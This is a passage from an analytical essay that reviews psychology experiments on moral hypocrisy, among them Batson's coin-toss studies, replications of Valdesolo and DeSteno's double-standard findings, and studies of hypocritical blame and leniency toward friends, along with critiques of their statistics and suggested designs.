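In the first study by Dong and colleagues, 70 people recalled a time when someone else had behaved badly, for example by littering or cheating, and they themselves had behaved better or felt sure they would have. Another 69 recalled someone whose good deed had made them feel inferior, and 79 described a typical day. They all then assigned the tasks. The researchers counted both using the coin and taking the long task as moral choices, since either looks better than openly taking the short task.

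Recalling their own superiority did not make people more likely to choose morally overall, but it did for those with a strong moral identity. Among people who recalled being superior, each extra point of moral identity multiplied the odds of a moral choice by 1.79. In the other two groups, moral identity made practically no difference. Among those who flipped the coin, neither recalling superiority nor moral identity predicted who would report a win.

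The second study used false test results instead of memories and found the same pattern more strongly. When people with a strong moral identity were told they were morally superior, their odds of choosing the long task or the randomizer roughly tripled. For people with a weak moral identity, the odds fell by almost two thirds, as if they now felt entitled to be selfish. But the much larger third study found no sign of this pattern (p = 0.75), only a small effect of feeling superior, regardless of moral identity.

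Dong and colleagues suggest that the results differ because participants in the third study had stronger moral identities. Part of that explanation seems to depend on an error. They compare the third study's average of 6.21 with an average of 5.21 for the first, but earlier in the article they give the first study's average as 5.93. The 5.21 is the average of a different measure, how moral people in the superiority group considered themselves. With 5.93, the difference is less than a third as large, which makes it a less convincing reason for the combination to disappear.

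The steadier finding is that feeling superior makes people choose better-looking options without making them more honest. Even this finding doesn't show whether they do so for their self-image or their reputation. The researchers could see the first choice, and the participants worked on online platforms where their future earnings depended on approval ratings, so they might have chosen the coin to please themselves, the researchers, or both.

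### What each account explains

Some of the findings fit one account much better than the others.

| Finding | Avoiding the comparison | Hoping to win, then making excuses | Managing impressions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batson's flippers divided the tasks fairly in front of a mirror | Explains it | Explains it if a mirror makes excuses harder | Explains it only if the mirror felt like an audience |
| Fudgers rated themselves above people who took the better task openly | Explains it | Explains it | Explains it only if they also wanted to impress the experimenter |
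| More people flipped when the other participant would hear about it, but the division stayed the same | Does not explain the extra flipping | Does not explain the extra flipping | Explains it |
| Only 4 of 32 dictators chose a binding coin | Neither predicts it nor conflicts with it | Conflicts with it, though an equal split was available | Explains it |
| About six in ten losers in the online coin studies accepted the long task | Does not explain it | Explains it if they found no excuse | Does not explain it |

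Avoiding the comparison is a theory about how people feel after they cheat. The other two accounts are mainly about why people flip the coin, so either can be combined with it. Dana might flip to look good or flip in good faith, and in either case override the coin and then avoid thinking about what she has done. The other two accounts disagree about whether she already intends to ignore a loss when she picks up the coin.

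Experiments differ on whether people who flip the coin intend to obey it. In Cologne, every flipper claimed the larger sum and hardly anyone wanted a binding coin, so most of them probably intended to keep the money however the coin fell. In the online coin studies, most losers kept to the result. At least some of them must have meant to obey the coin when they chose it, and impression management doesn't explain why they did so once nobody could check. Batson's students overrode the coin nearly as often as the dictators did, but they had no equal split to choose instead, so they had more reason to want an honest toss. If an experimenter offered half of such students an ordinary coin and the other half a binding one, Lin and Miller would expect about as many to flip in each group. If people flip only because they can ignore the result, far fewer should choose the binding coin.

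## When the cost rises, and whether the principle was theirs

In a similar experiment, Batson, Jo-Ann Tsang and Elizabeth Thompson gave students doing the usual task the option of having the experimenter flip the coin. Students who accepted could no longer ignore a losing toss. According to Sie, 80% of the students who decided to use a coin let the experimenter flip it.

In another version, anyone who did badly at the dull task would get mild but uncomfortable electric shocks. The share of participants who handed over the coin fell to 25%, and half simply gave themselves the better task.

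### Why hypocrisy does not predict the 80%

A hypocrite in Batson's sense should keep control of the coin flip. If the experimenter flips the coin, she will still seem fair, but half the time she will get the dull task.

In *Four Motives for Community Involvement*, Batson, Ahmad and Tsang (2002) distinguish ultimate goals, which people seek for their own sake, from instrumental goals, which they seek only as a step towards something else. People therefore tend to drop an instrumental goal when they find an easier way to get what they want. For example, a student might volunteer at a nursing home to improve her résumé. She achieves that goal on her first visit, so she is unlikely to keep volunteering. Someone who flips a coin only to seem fair likewise achieves her goal as soon as she flips it. Giving the other person an equal chance requires a further sacrifice, yet most of the coin users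 accepted it.

For this reason, *Why Don't Moral People Act Morally?* adds overpowered integrity as a possible explanation. On this account, the students who handed over the coin meant to be fair, but many would have given up that aim if the dull task had involved shocks.

This can be made more exact. Let t again be what the raffle task is worth to Dana over the dull one, and f what abiding by a fair toss is worth to her. Her statement and her conduct seemed to rank the two in opposite orders. But before the coin lands, she has an even chance of winning, so agreeing to a fair toss costs her only t/2 on average. After she loses, abiding by it costs her all of t. Dana can therefore sincerely endorse the toss and still override it if

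t/2 < f < t

Suppose t is 10 and f is 6. She loses 5 on average from a fair toss, so she agrees to it. If she flips the coin herself and it goes against her, she would lose 10 by obeying it and only 6 by overriding it, so she overrides it. If she can foresee this, she has a reason to let the experimenter flip instead, because a toss she would override gives the other person no real chance. Now suppose the threat of shocks raises t to 30. She would lose 15 on average from a fair toss, so she takes the raffle task openly, although she values fairness as much as before.

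The same values would explain why students in Study 3 of 1997 were more willing to accept an assignment that favoured them than one that did not. If they accepted an assignment they already knew to be bad, they would lose the full t.

Sie quotes Batson and Thompson as saying that setting morality aside whenever it has a personal cost is "tantamount to having no real principles at all". That description would fit someone who never gave anything up for a principle, but it is too harsh on Dana, who will pay 5 for fairness but not 10.

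Sie also mentions a version with electric shocks in which students could only flip the coin themselves. About 30% used it, compared with half in the original experiment, and everyone took the better task. Pure hypocrisy doesn't obviously predict this decline, because a student willing to fudge the toss risks nothing by flipping, however unpleasant the other task is. Some students who would normally flip may have been sincere and stopped once they had more to lose. But the shocks may also have let students feel justified without a coin, if they thought nobody could expect them to volunteer for shocks.

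### How much weight the experiment can bear

The experiment with the experimenter's coin is hard to assess. Sie lists it as a 2000 unpublished manuscript, *Weakness of will*, and the figures come from a short review that Batson and Thompson published the following year. Percentages alone don't show how many students took part. If ten students used a coin in the first version and four in the version with shocks, a drop from eight of ten to one of four would have a p-value of about 0.09, so chance could reasonably explain it.

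It is also not entirely clear from Sie's summary what the 25% refers to. It most naturally means a quarter of those who used a coin. Half of the participants openly took the better task, so on that reading at most one participant in eight handed over the coin. If it instead means a quarter of all participants, at least half of the coin users still handed it over, and the effect of the shocks was much smaller.

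Hypocrisy could also produce the 80%. The experimenter knows who handed over the coin, and a student who insists on flipping it herself in private, just after someone has offered to do it for her, may look as if she is planning to cheat. She might hand over the coin just to avoid suspicion, if avoiding it is worth more to her than t/2. The threat of shocks would raise t/2, so this explanation also predicts the drop to 25%. To rule it out, the experimenters would have had to let students choose a binding toss without anyone knowing.

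The result conflicts less than it seems with Lönnqvist and colleagues' finding that hardly any dictators wanted a coin they couldn't rig, because the 80% is a share of coin users and their figure is a share of all dictators. If half of Batson's students used a coin, as in 1997, about 40% of all students handed it over, compared with the 12.5% of dictators who wanted one they couldn't rig. The dictators could also choose an equal split, which may account for much of the remaining difference.

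Batson (2008) later concluded in *Moral masquerades* that the experiments had produced considerable evidence of hypocrisy but little of integrity. Carbonell reports that in the studies cited in Batson's 2016 book, between 10% and 32% of participants showed integrity as Batson defines it, by dividing things fairly even when they could have cheated. These figures probably underestimate how many people care about fairness to some extent, because they leave out anyone who would have accepted a binding toss but cheated after losing an ordinary one.

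### Did the students accept the rule at all?

The overpowered integrity explanation still assumes that the students held the equal-chance rule. Sie doubts this, partly because the experimenter supplied the rule. Even asking for the most moral way to divide the tasks suggests that the division is a moral question. Sie thinks students would infer that the other person is in an equal position, since otherwise there would be no reason to mention fairness.

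The mirror study in which nobody mentioned a standard beforehand gives this some support. Sie reports how the students facing the mirror answered when asked about the most moral way to assign the tasks. Four said to take the better task oneself, three said to give it to the other person, three named a random method, and five said there was no morally right way. (That makes 15 answers, although Sie gives the number of students as 14.) Few of them therefore named the rule by which Batson's team judged the other students.

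Batson and colleagues thought the students were fitting their standards to their conduct, but Sie suggests that the mirror may have made them more honest about which principles they really accept. Both readings fit because the students had already divided the tasks when they answered. To help decide between them, researchers could ask students the same question in front of a mirror before they know that they will be choosing for themselves. If the students still rarely named a random method, they couldn't be making excuses for their own choice.

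However, the experimenter's influence can't be the full explanation. In Study 1 of the 1997 paper, hardly any students said that taking the raffle task for themselves was the moral choice, even though no one had mentioned a rule. The question may have prompted them to think in moral terms, but it didn't specify which answer to give.

### The bracelet

Sie also argues that Dana's position doesn't clearly call for an equal chance. Suppose two people kneel at the same moment to help someone pick up spilled groceries, and both see an expensive-looking bracelet within reach. It would be awkward for either of them to grab it, because each can see that the other has an equal claim. But if one of them kneels first and sees the bracelet before the other arrives, Sie thinks the first person need not share it.

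Small changes to the case affect our reactions. If a carton of cereal hides the bracelet from the second person, the first can say "Now look what I found" without embarrassment. If the second person is a close friend, claiming the bracelet would be awkward even with the carton in the way. Sie compares this to competing for a parking space or a restaurant table, where meeting the other person's eye makes it hard to deny that you are both in the same position.

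Dana resembles the person who kneels first, since the other participant is out of sight. Proposing a coin toss would be kind, but Sie thinks people in Dana's position don't normally regard it as their duty.

The comparison has some weaknesses. An expensive bracelet probably belongs to somebody, quite possibly the person who dropped the groceries, so our feelings about which finder may keep it are an unreliable guide to fairness. The second passer-by also loses nothing by going without it, whereas Dana leaves a stranger with a tedious task that one of the two must do. A closer case might be an employee whose manager asks her to divide the weekend shifts between herself and an absent colleague. Many people would think it unfair if she always took the better shift, even though the manager happened to ask her first.

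Batson could also use Sie's explanation of the carton to support his own view. In that explanation, the first person feels free to take the bracelet because they can plausibly deny that the other person is in the same position. But someone who shares only when an equal claim is too obvious to deny seems to care about appearing fair, which is what Batson means by hypocrisy. Sie may be right about how people treat strangers, but this doesn't show that people are being fair by their own standards.

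### Required or exemplary

Sie's remaining point is that "moral" can describe two kinds of act. An act can be required, so that others may reasonably blame us for not doing it, or exemplary, so that it deserves praise but leaving it undone isn't wrong. In Sie's example, most parents would agree that it would be good to invite a neglected and very difficult child over to play with their daughter, but they wouldn't think it a duty.

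A student who is asked "What would be the most moral way to assign the tasks?" may take it as a question about exemplary conduct. She names the coin toss, then assigns herself the raffle task and gives herself a mediocre rating. If she meant only that a toss would be admirable, she hasn't broken any principle she holds. Some people may aim only to be about as moral as everyone else, so they can name the exemplary act without committing themselves to it.

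This would also explain why fewer students handed over the coin when the dull task carried shocks. We expect people to be less generous when generosity requires a greater sacrifice. But people sometimes break real obligations for the same reason, so the effect of the shocks doesn't show which kind of principle the students had in mind.

Sie also objects that Batson's team treats it as easy to identify which principle applies. This isn't entirely fair, since Batson, Ahmad and Tsang call knowing when and how a principle applies the major problem with relying on principles to motivate people. But they then describe how good people are at persuading themselves that a principle doesn't apply to them, and Sie would say that sometimes those people are right. So the two sides disagree less about what students do than about whether "I was the one who got to choose" is an excuse or a good reason.

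### What the ratings and the sham tosses add

The best reply to Sie begins with the students' low ratings of themselves, especially in Study 2, where those who took the raffle task without flipping the coin averaged 3.56. That seems low if they considered the act perfectly acceptable.

However, the scale gave students no clear way to say that an act was permissible but not admirable. Some may have used the middle of the scale to say this, so the average of 4.4 in Study 1 is compatible with Sie's reading. The average of 3.56 is harder to explain that way, but it comes from only nine students, and they had just heard that a fair toss was available.

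The sham tosses are harder for Sie to explain. A student who believes she may take the raffle task has no need to flip a coin and then ignore the result. In *Getting Less Cynical about Virtue*, the philosopher May (2017) asks why people "fiddle with the flip" when they believe nobody will find out. He argues that only someone who cares about upholding a principle would bother, in private, to justify breaking it. In his view, wanting to appear moral to oneself already involves some integrity, and most participants probably had both selfish and moral motives.

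Batson could answer that people only want to avoid feeling guilty, which would be a selfish goal. May replies that guilt presupposes a concern to be moral, because someone who cared only about punishment would feel fear instead. But people can feel guilty about breaking rules they no longer believe in. For example, a woman from a strictly religious family might feel guilty about working on the Sabbath decades after losing her faith. Her guilt shows that the rule still influences her, though she would no longer tell anyone to follow it.

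Sham tosses are therefore strong evidence that the equal-chance rule meant something to the students. But they don't show that the students considered it binding, since people also fake generosity. A man who pretends to have given to charity may want credit for the gift without thinking he had a duty to give. Sie accepts that the rule influenced the students. It is still disputed whether they had ever accepted it as a rule for situations like theirs.

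### Measuring whether someone holds a principle

To settle this, researchers need to supplement the usual coin-toss experiments by asking students, before they choose, whether taking the better task without a toss would be wrong, acceptable, or merely less good than it could be. A scale from "not morally right" to "morally right" doesn't distinguish between these answers.

The experimenter should say nothing about fairness beforehand and should tell students that a computer picked at random which of the two would divide the tasks. Students would then find it hard to deny that they and the other person were in equal positions, without the other person watching. Since the question might make students behave better, a second group should choose without hearing it.

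An experimenter could offer every student a binding coin toss by a machine, with no way for anyone to find out who chose it. For some students the worse task would be only dull, and for others it would be much more unpleasant. Students could not gain by faking the toss or use it to impress the experimenter.

A student who says it is acceptable to take the better task, and then takes it, hasn't broken her own principles. She may agree that a coin toss would be admirable, but she only recognizes that principle and does not hold it as a rule. If she says taking the better task is wrong but still refuses the toss when the other task is merely dull, either she said what she thought people wanted to hear or she cares very little about the rule. Overpowered integrity predicts that students who call taking the better task wrong will usually accept the toss when the other task is merely dull, but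 often refuse it when that task is much worse.

Experimenters should ask students to judge a stranger's choice as well as their own. A student who would blame a stranger for taking the better task can't easily claim that tossing a coin is admirable but not required. But she might still not follow the rule herself. Batson, Ahmad and Tsang suggest that people may use moral principles more to praise and condemn others than to motivate their own conduct.

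## Judging oneself and others for the same act

Someone who breaks a rule may still condemn other people for breaking it. In 2007 Piercarlo Valdesolo and David DeSteno, psychologists at Northeastern University, tested this on 76 people with a version of Batson's task. According to Jones (2011), a blogger, one person would spend 10 minutes on a short survey and a photo hunt, while the other would spend 45 minutes on logic puzzles and a tedious mental rotation exercise. Participants who had to choose could assign the tasks randomly or as they liked.

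About 88% of participants skipped the random procedure and took the easy task, according to Northeastern University (2007). They rated their own fairness at about 4 on a seven-point scale. Other participants watched a stranger make the same choice and rated the stranger's fairness at about 3.

The remaining participants judged someone from their own group or from another one. Valdesolo and DeSteno created these groups by giving people an estimation task and then telling them they were "overestimators" or "underestimators". The labels meant nothing, but people were more forgiving when the person who took the easy task shared their label. Jones says they rated such a person as fairer than other participants rated themselves, whereas Northeastern University says only that the two were judged alike. Both accounts can be true if the difference was too small to be statistically significant.

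These averages come from very few people. *Moral Hypocrisy: Definition and a Demonstration* (2012), a blog summary of the experiment, says that all but two of the choosers took the easy task. Combined with the figure of 88%, this implies that 15 of 17 took it, so the average self-rating of 4 comes from about 15 people. If the other three groups had about 20 people each, a difference between self and stranger would have to reach about 0.7 standard deviations to be significant. Small studies that find significant differences tend to overestimate them, because a difference is more likely to reach significance when chance has inflated it.

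### A larger repetition

Robertson, Akles and Van Bavel (2024), in *Preregistered Replication and Extension of "Moral Hypocrisy"*, repeated the experiment online with 610 Americans and did not get the original result. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Making Sense of Moral Hypocrisy*, participants estimated how many dots were on a screen and received one of the two labels at random. They then joined an online chat with three others, some of whom had the other label, and talked about belonging to their groups. After rating how much they valued their membership, they learned that either they or another participant would assign the tasks. The easy task was 8 minutes of spotting differences between pictures, and the hard one was 20 minutes of logic problems.

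Participants generally rated an out-group member who took the easy task as having acted as fairly as they had themselves, so the double standard did not appear in the comparison of self and other.

In the comparison between groups, participants as a whole did not favour their own group, but those who identified strongly with it did. This is weaker evidence than a difference across the whole sample would be, because the researchers could assign the labels at random but could not control how much people cared about them. People who quickly grow attached to a meaningless label may differ from others in many ways.

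In a second experiment, Robertson and colleagues replaced the labels with real political parties and recruited 606 people, half of them Democrats and half Republicans. This time, participants rated the choice as less fair when a member of the other party made it. This effect did not differ significantly between people with strong and weak party attachments. The task had nothing to do with politics, so these participants resembled Phil, the football fan who excuses Eagles supporters for behavior he condemns in others.

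Robertson and colleagues describe the first result as favouritism towards one's own group and the second as hostility towards the other group. When they pooled the two experiments, participants rated members of their own group as fairer overall. But the pooled result includes the political groups, so it can't show that a meaningless label is enough to bias people's judgments. FORRT's online atlas of replications records the outcome as "failed", which is accurate for the original pattern but leaves out the bias that Robertson and colleagues found.

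### People who took the hard task

Robertson and colleagues rightly excluded "altruists", people who took the hard task themselves instead of giving it to someone else. An altruist who rates her own conduct is rating a generous act, while someone who watches another person take the easy task is rating a selfish one. Including altruists might have made people seem lenient towards themselves just because some of them had behaved better.

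Excluding the people who did not take the easy task creates another problem, however. Those who remain were willing to take it, and they may think doing so is fairly acceptable no matter who does it. The group judging someone else still includes would-be altruists, who probably find it less acceptable. The two groups could therefore give different ratings even if nobody had a double standard.

Suppose that everyone who would take the easy task rates the act 4, whoever does it, and that everyone who wouldn't rates it 1. If 12% of people wouldn't take it, as in the 2007 study, observers will average 3.64 and choosers 4. Selection would then explain about a third of the original one-point gap. If 30% wouldn't take it, observers will average 3.1, and selection would explain nearly all of the gap.

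The bias makes a double standard easier to find, so a failure to find one is more persuasive. An experimenter could remove the bias by asking observers beforehand which task they would have taken and comparing the choosers only with observers who would have made the same choice.

### What the move online may have changed

Taking the easy task saved people 35 minutes in the original experiment but only 12 online, so online participants had less to gain and perhaps less to excuse. More of them may also have been willing to take the hard task, which would make the choice of whom to exclude more important.

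The chat could also affect the results. Someone who has just exchanged messages with three other people may find it harder to see one of them as an outsider than someone who watches a stranger on video. Chatting could also make participants feel guiltier about leaving one of the others with the logic problems, and so rate themselves lower.

But the online setting can't have suppressed every bias, since the second experiment used the same method and people still rated the other party lower. If the difference appeared only when people saved more than 12 minutes, or had never spoken to the other person, it would also be narrower than the 2007 study seemed to show. The simplest explanation is that the original study was small and overestimated the effect.

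### Judging while remembering digits

In 2008 Valdesolo and DeSteno asked whether people are lenient towards themselves automatically or only with effort. *Working to Ignore Our Vice* (Schwitzgebel, 2008) distinguishes the two possibilities. On one model, we immediately see whatever we do as more or less all right, and any rationalizing comes later. On the other, we first see our act as we would see anyone else's, and then have to talk ourselves out of that impression.

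The tasks were similar to those used in 2007. The instructions mentioned that some people thought it fairest to give both participants an equal chance, but 93% of choosers took the easy task. Some then rated their own fairness without distraction, while others rated it while trying to remember strings of seven digits. Another group watched a confederate of the experimenters take the easy task and rated that person's fairness.

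People with no digits to remember rated themselves as fairer than observers rated the confederate, with averages of 4.5 and 3.1 out of 7, according to Begley's *Do as I Say, Not as I Do*. People who had to remember digits judged their own choice as harshly as someone else's.

Press accounts disagree about the details. Begley writes that 87 of 94 participants took the easy task and that all of them judged another person more harshly than themselves. Live Science's *Why We're All Moral Hypocrites* says that 85% of 42 people took it, and that 43 others watched strangers. Northeastern University's announcement (2008) and Schwitzgebel also describe separate groups of choosers and observers. If the groups were separate, nobody rated both themselves and another person, so Begley's claim about every participant can't be correct.

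DeSteno concluded that hypocrisy comes from deliberate justification, and that at a more basic level people react badly to unfairness whether they or others are responsible. Valdesolo added that people given time to think come up with reasons why what they did wasn't so bad. This supports Schwitzgebel's second model.

According to Jones, people with digits to remember became harsher on themselves and no more lenient towards others. Carelessness probably doesn't explain this, because careless answers should drift towards the middle of the scale, which would raise people's ratings of others as well as lower their ratings of themselves.

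It is less certain that the harsh judgment was a gut reaction. The experimenter had just told participants that some people considered an equal chance fairest. Participants busy remembering seven digits may have relied on the last thing they heard about fairness. If so, the results would show what people say when they can't think of a reply to the experimenter. Repeating the study without that remark would help settle this.

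Valdesolo and DeSteno also gave people the digits to memorize only after they had chosen a task. By then nearly everyone had taken the easy one, so any basic aversion to unfairness had not stopped them. The experiment is evidence about how people excuse a selfish act, but it did not test whether they would act more fairly on instinct.

### Distraction and fatigue

Sun and colleagues found that people excused themselves more when they were mentally tired, although they would presumably do so less if it took mental effort. In their first study, they divided 150 Chinese undergraduates into three groups. One group memorized mixed strings such as "f594jn8", and a control group memorized easy ones such as "3333333". The third did a Stroop task, in which a word such as "red" appears in blue and the person must name the colour of the letters while ignoring the word. The mixed strings and the Stroop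 task were meant to tire the students' self-control, an effect psychologists call ego depletion.

All the students rated how acceptable they found misdeeds by themselves and by other people. Students in the control group rated their own misdeeds an average of 0.50 points more acceptable than other people's. This double standard almost disappeared among students distracted by having to remember difficult strings (0.03) and doubled among those tired by the Stroop task (1.01).

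Sun and colleagues explain the contrast by saying that distracted people lack the capacity to build excuses, whereas tired people lack the self-control to resist hypocrisy. But if self-control normally holds leniency back, leniency must come easily. The fatigue result therefore fits Schwitzgebel's first model, while the distraction result fits the second. Perhaps people have quick impulses both to condemn and to excuse themselves, in which case we can't tell from either result which comes first.

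The effects are also surprisingly large. The tired students' average double standard was 3.1 standard deviations above that of the distracted students. If the scores followed bell curves, a randomly chosen tired student would show a larger double standard than a randomly chosen distracted one about 99% of the time. Very few experiments on moral judgment find differences this large, and Sun and colleagues had chosen their sample size to detect an effect about a fifth as large as they found.

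The students' reports about the memory task make this harder to believe. They rated how much it had interfered with their reading at 2.90 out of 7 on average, compared with 2.14 in the control group. That is a difference of 0.57 standard deviations, yet the task apparently reduced the double standard by 1.48 standard deviations. It would be odd if a distraction that people hardly noticed changed their moral judgments so much.

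There are particular reasons to doubt the result for fatigue. Psychologists dispute whether self-control is a resource that runs down, and Sun and colleagues' only check that it had run down was to ask students how tired and drained they felt. They asked the Stroop group these questions before the moral judgments, but asked the control group afterwards. A student who has just reported feeling exhausted may judge herself more leniently because she has been reminded of an excuse, even if her self-control is unimpaired.

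In a later study by the same team, distraction increased the double standard instead of reducing it when students were in a bad mood. So even if distraction does make people judge themselves as they judge others, it may do so only when they are not in a bad mood.

### Blaming others for trades one would make

Many of these experiments compare one person's rating of herself with another person's rating of a stranger. *Hypocritical blame is associated with reduced prosocial motivation* (Contreras-Huerta, Yu and colleagues, 2025) instead takes both ratings from the same person, using data that Yu and colleagues first published in 2022.

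In the first session, 61 people traded money against electric shocks to a stranger, as in the task described earlier. The researchers used these choices to estimate how likely each person was to choose the harmful option in each trade. At least a week later, the participants saw the same trades again, without being told they were repeats, and rated how blameworthy someone else was for choosing the harmful option. The delay made it difficult for people to match their blame ratings to their own earlier choices.

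Their score for hypocritical blame is

H = p₁B₁ + p₂B₂ + … + pₙBₙ

where pᵢ is the probability that the person would choose the harmful option in trade i, and Bᵢ is how much they blame someone else for choosing it. A trade adds a lot to the score only if the person would probably accept it and also condemns others for accepting it.

For example, suppose that Rosa and Tom would each accept a well-paid trade with a probability of 0.9, a moderately paid one with 0.5, and a badly paid one with 0.1. On a scale from 0 to 1, Rosa blames people 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 for these trades, so she mainly blames them for trades she would usually refuse. Her score is 0.09 + 0.25 + 0.09 = 0.43. Tom blames people 0.9 for all three, so his score is 0.81 + 0.45 + 0.09 = 1.35. Someone as harsh as Tom who would accept each trade with a probability of 0.1 would score 0.27.

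Contreras-Huerta and colleagues report that 97% of participants showed at least some hypocrisy. But almost anyone who blames others at all will have a hypocrisy score above zero, because the estimated probability of harming someone is rarely exactly zero. The differences between participants' scores are therefore more informative than the percentage.

The score also doesn't establish a double standard, because participants never said how much they blamed themselves. Tom may think he is just as bad as anyone else who accepts the money. In the 2022 analysis, participants with higher scores felt more conflict and guilt while making their own choices, which suggests that some people like Tom do judge themselves this way rather than excuse the trade. Tom's blame could then give a value learner honest evidence of a principle he fails to live up to.

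To test whether such people are especially reluctant to make an effort for others, the researchers had the same participants squeeze a handle for money. In each round, they could rest for a small reward or squeeze at 30% to 70% of their maximum strength for a larger one. The money went to themselves in half the rounds and to an anonymous stranger in the other half.

People with higher hypocritical blame chose to work less often for a stranger than for themselves (p < 0.001). When they did work for the stranger, they squeezed less hard. They were about as willing as everyone else to work for their own benefit, so laziness alone doesn't explain the difference.

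Contreras-Huerta and colleagues suggest that the effort of helping may overpower these people's good intentions, as in Batson's overpowered integrity. If so, they should differ most from others when helping is hard. But the difference was clearest when helping took little effort and earned the stranger a good reward, and it disappeared as the effort increased. This may be because few people squeezed hard for a stranger whatever their score, which would leave little room for a difference. Still, when people won't make a small effort for a large benefit to someone else, the effort doesn't seem to be overpowering their good intentions.

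Selfishness could make people both more willing to deliver shocks, which raises their score, and more reluctant to help. The researchers therefore controlled for aversion to harming others, which was hardly related to willingness to work for them (a correlation of 0.10). But with only 61 people, the 95% confidence interval for that correlation runs from about −0.16 to 0.34, so a moderate relationship remains possible.

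### Reputation and moral identity

Dong, Kupfer and colleagues (2023), in *Being good to look good*, argue that some people who describe themselves as highly moral apply their standards unevenly. Condemning others is an easy way to look good, while meeting the same standard oneself can require sacrifice. People who claim a strong moral character partly for their reputation would therefore judge others more harshly than themselves.

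Their first study used interviews with 34,323 people from the 2004 European Social Survey. Respondents said how wrong it was to do things such as exaggerate an insurance claim, and later said how often they had done such things themselves. The researchers measured moral character by how much people valued caring for and understanding others, and concern for reputation by how much they valued respect, admiration and success.

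People with stronger moral values judged the misdeeds more harshly, and this link was very slightly stronger among those who cared a lot about their reputation. Each extra point on the six-point scale of moral values raised the judgment of wrongness by 0.10 on a four-point scale in that group, and by 0.07 among people who cared less.

People with stronger moral values also reported fewer misdeeds of their own, as we would expect if they lived by their principles. Dong, Kupfer and colleagues suggest that some respondents may have hidden their misdeeds from the interviewer to look good. They may have, but then the survey can hardly count against the theory, because it would also have looked like hypocrisy if moral people had admitted to more misdeeds. Respondents also judged only how wrong the acts were in general, so the survey can't show whether they judged themselves differently from others.

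The better evidence comes from their later experiments, which had 700 participants in total and used written scenarios and real behaviour. People who scored higher on sensitivity to injustice or on moral identity judged other people's misdeeds more harshly than their own, particularly if they cared about social status or adjusted their behaviour to please others.

Pu, Liu and Jiao (2026), in *Seemingly Moral, But Isn't*, found a similar pattern in China. In a survey of 885 people, participants rated their own misdeeds as more acceptable than other people's, and the difference was larger among those with a strong moral identity. In a second study of 660 people, some participants copied out nine words for moral traits and used several of them in a short story about themselves, while others copied out neutral words. The double standard was larger in the group given moral words. Because the researchers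 decided who copied which words, the second study is better evidence that thinking of oneself as moral can cause the difference.

Someone with a larger double standard can still be stricter with himself. Pu and colleagues also found that moral identity raises people's standards. Suppose a man with a weak moral identity rates the acceptability of his own misdeeds at 5 and other people's at 4, while a woman with a strong one rates hers at 4 and other people's at 2. Her double standard is twice as large as his, but she judges herself more strictly. Predicting which of them is more likely to cheat from the size of the double standard could therefore give the wrong answer.

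In their last study, Pu and colleagues asked 344 people with a strong moral identity to recall something immoral they had done and later to divide money between themselves, another person and charity. Participants whom the researchers had encouraged to think about improving themselves took no more than they gave the other person, while the rest took more. This may show that a wish to improve makes people less selfish, but it is weak evidence about double standards in judgment, because taking more money for oneself isn't the same as judging oneself more leniently.

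These findings resemble those of Dong and colleagues in the coin studies, where people with a strong moral identity avoided open selfishness but seemed no more honest about a private toss. In both cases, people who care about being moral do better on what is most visible. Neither result proves that they care only about appearances, though. People who think a lot about morality may notice others' faults more easily and have more practice explaining their own.

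### Friends and partners

People can also judge themselves more harshly than others for the same act. In *Other-serving double standards*, Weiss and Burgmer (2021) found this pattern, called hypercrisy, when the other person was a friend or partner. In their first study, 452 people in Britain read about six selfish acts, such as keeping too much change from a cashier or claiming pay for hours not worked. One group imagined considering each act themselves, another imagined a close friend considering it, and a third imagined a stranger. They all rated how acceptable the act would be from 1 to 9.

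| Who was considering the act | Average acceptability (1–9) |
|---|---|
| A close friend | 4.75 |
| The participant | 3.94 |
| A stranger | 3.81 |

People were clearly more lenient towards their friends than towards themselves. They were only slightly more lenient towards themselves than towards strangers, and that difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.48). With about 150 people in each group, a large difference would probably have shown up.

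This adds to the doubts that Robertson and colleagues raised about the basic double standard. Weiss and Burgmer point out that few earlier studies had found it under neutral conditions. But their participants only imagined a misdeed, so they had no actual guilt to relieve, whereas participants in the 2007 study had just left someone with 45 minutes of work. This can't be the whole explanation, because Pu and colleagues' Chinese participants also rated scenarios and did favour themselves. The scenarios and samples both differed, and either could explain the conflicting results.

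Weiss and Burgmer's other two studies concerned wrongs within the relationship. In one, 307 German students rated acts such as inventing a headache to get out of seeing a friend. Their ratings averaged 4.58 out of 9 when the friend did it to them and 3.17 when they did it to the friend. The article reports an effect of 0.54 standard deviations, but its averages imply about 1.3. In the other study, 260 Americans rated similar acts by themselves or their romantic partners. The ratings averaged 2.73 out of 7 for their own acts and 3.34 for their partners' acts.

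This may not be a double standard. If a friend lies to me about a headache, I am entitled to let it go because I am the one wronged, but if I lie to my friend, I can't forgive myself on my friend's behalf. By Rossi's test, the two cases may differ in a relevant way, so someone who treats them differently needn't be inconsistent. Weiss and Burgmer acknowledge that these two studies changed the victim along with the wrongdoer. Their first study is more convincing because its victims were outsiders, such as the employer or the cashier.

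Weiss and Burgmer also asked participants how far they saw the relationship as a contest in which one person's gain is the other's loss. Those who saw it that way were more lenient about their own misdeeds, and so judged themselves and the other person more equally. Among the German students, the tendency to judge the friend more leniently was statistically significant up to a score of about 4.1 out of 7, and the average student scored 2. Among the Americans, it was significant up to about 3.6, roughly one standard deviation above their average.

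Judging oneself and others by the same standard is not always a sign of greater fairness. A woman who trusts her husband may excuse him for things she would blame herself for, and start judging them both alike only when she stops trusting him.

### Noticing one's own inconsistency

People might keep a double standard because they never notice it. Luptakova, Galizzi and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Do people better recognize inconsistencies in others' moral judgments than their own?*, using two preregistered online experiments with representative British samples of 814 and 1,623 people. In both, participants were more likely to recognize inconsistency in someone else's judgments than in their own.

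Luptakova and colleagues then tested three explanations. One was that people don't want to see their own inconsistencies. Having to account for one's judgments to others is supposed to reduce this kind of motivated reasoning, but varying social accountability made no difference. Another was that people examine others' judgments more carefully than their own. Participants did spend more time on other people's judgments, but this explained only a small part of the difference. The last was that people see inconsistency in others because they don't know the reasoning behind others' judgments. If so, participants should have been less confident when assessing others, but the study found no support for this.

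Finding no effect of accountability doesn't rule out motivated reasoning, because people may still protect their self-image even when they expect to explain themselves. But participants also overlooked their own inconsistencies in non-moral judgments, where they had no misdeed to excuse. They may still have wanted to see themselves as consistent. Some people who condemn in others what they accept in themselves may therefore never have compared the two judgments, and so may not be making excuses.

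## What people say is right, what they predict they will do, and what they do

Dana agrees that the coin should decide, but nobody has asked her whether she would obey it. She could say she wouldn't without contradicting herself. Most of the experiments so far compare the principle a person endorses with what she does, but don't record what she predicted she would do. Without that prediction, we can't tell someone who plans to break a rule from someone who expects to keep it and then doesn't.

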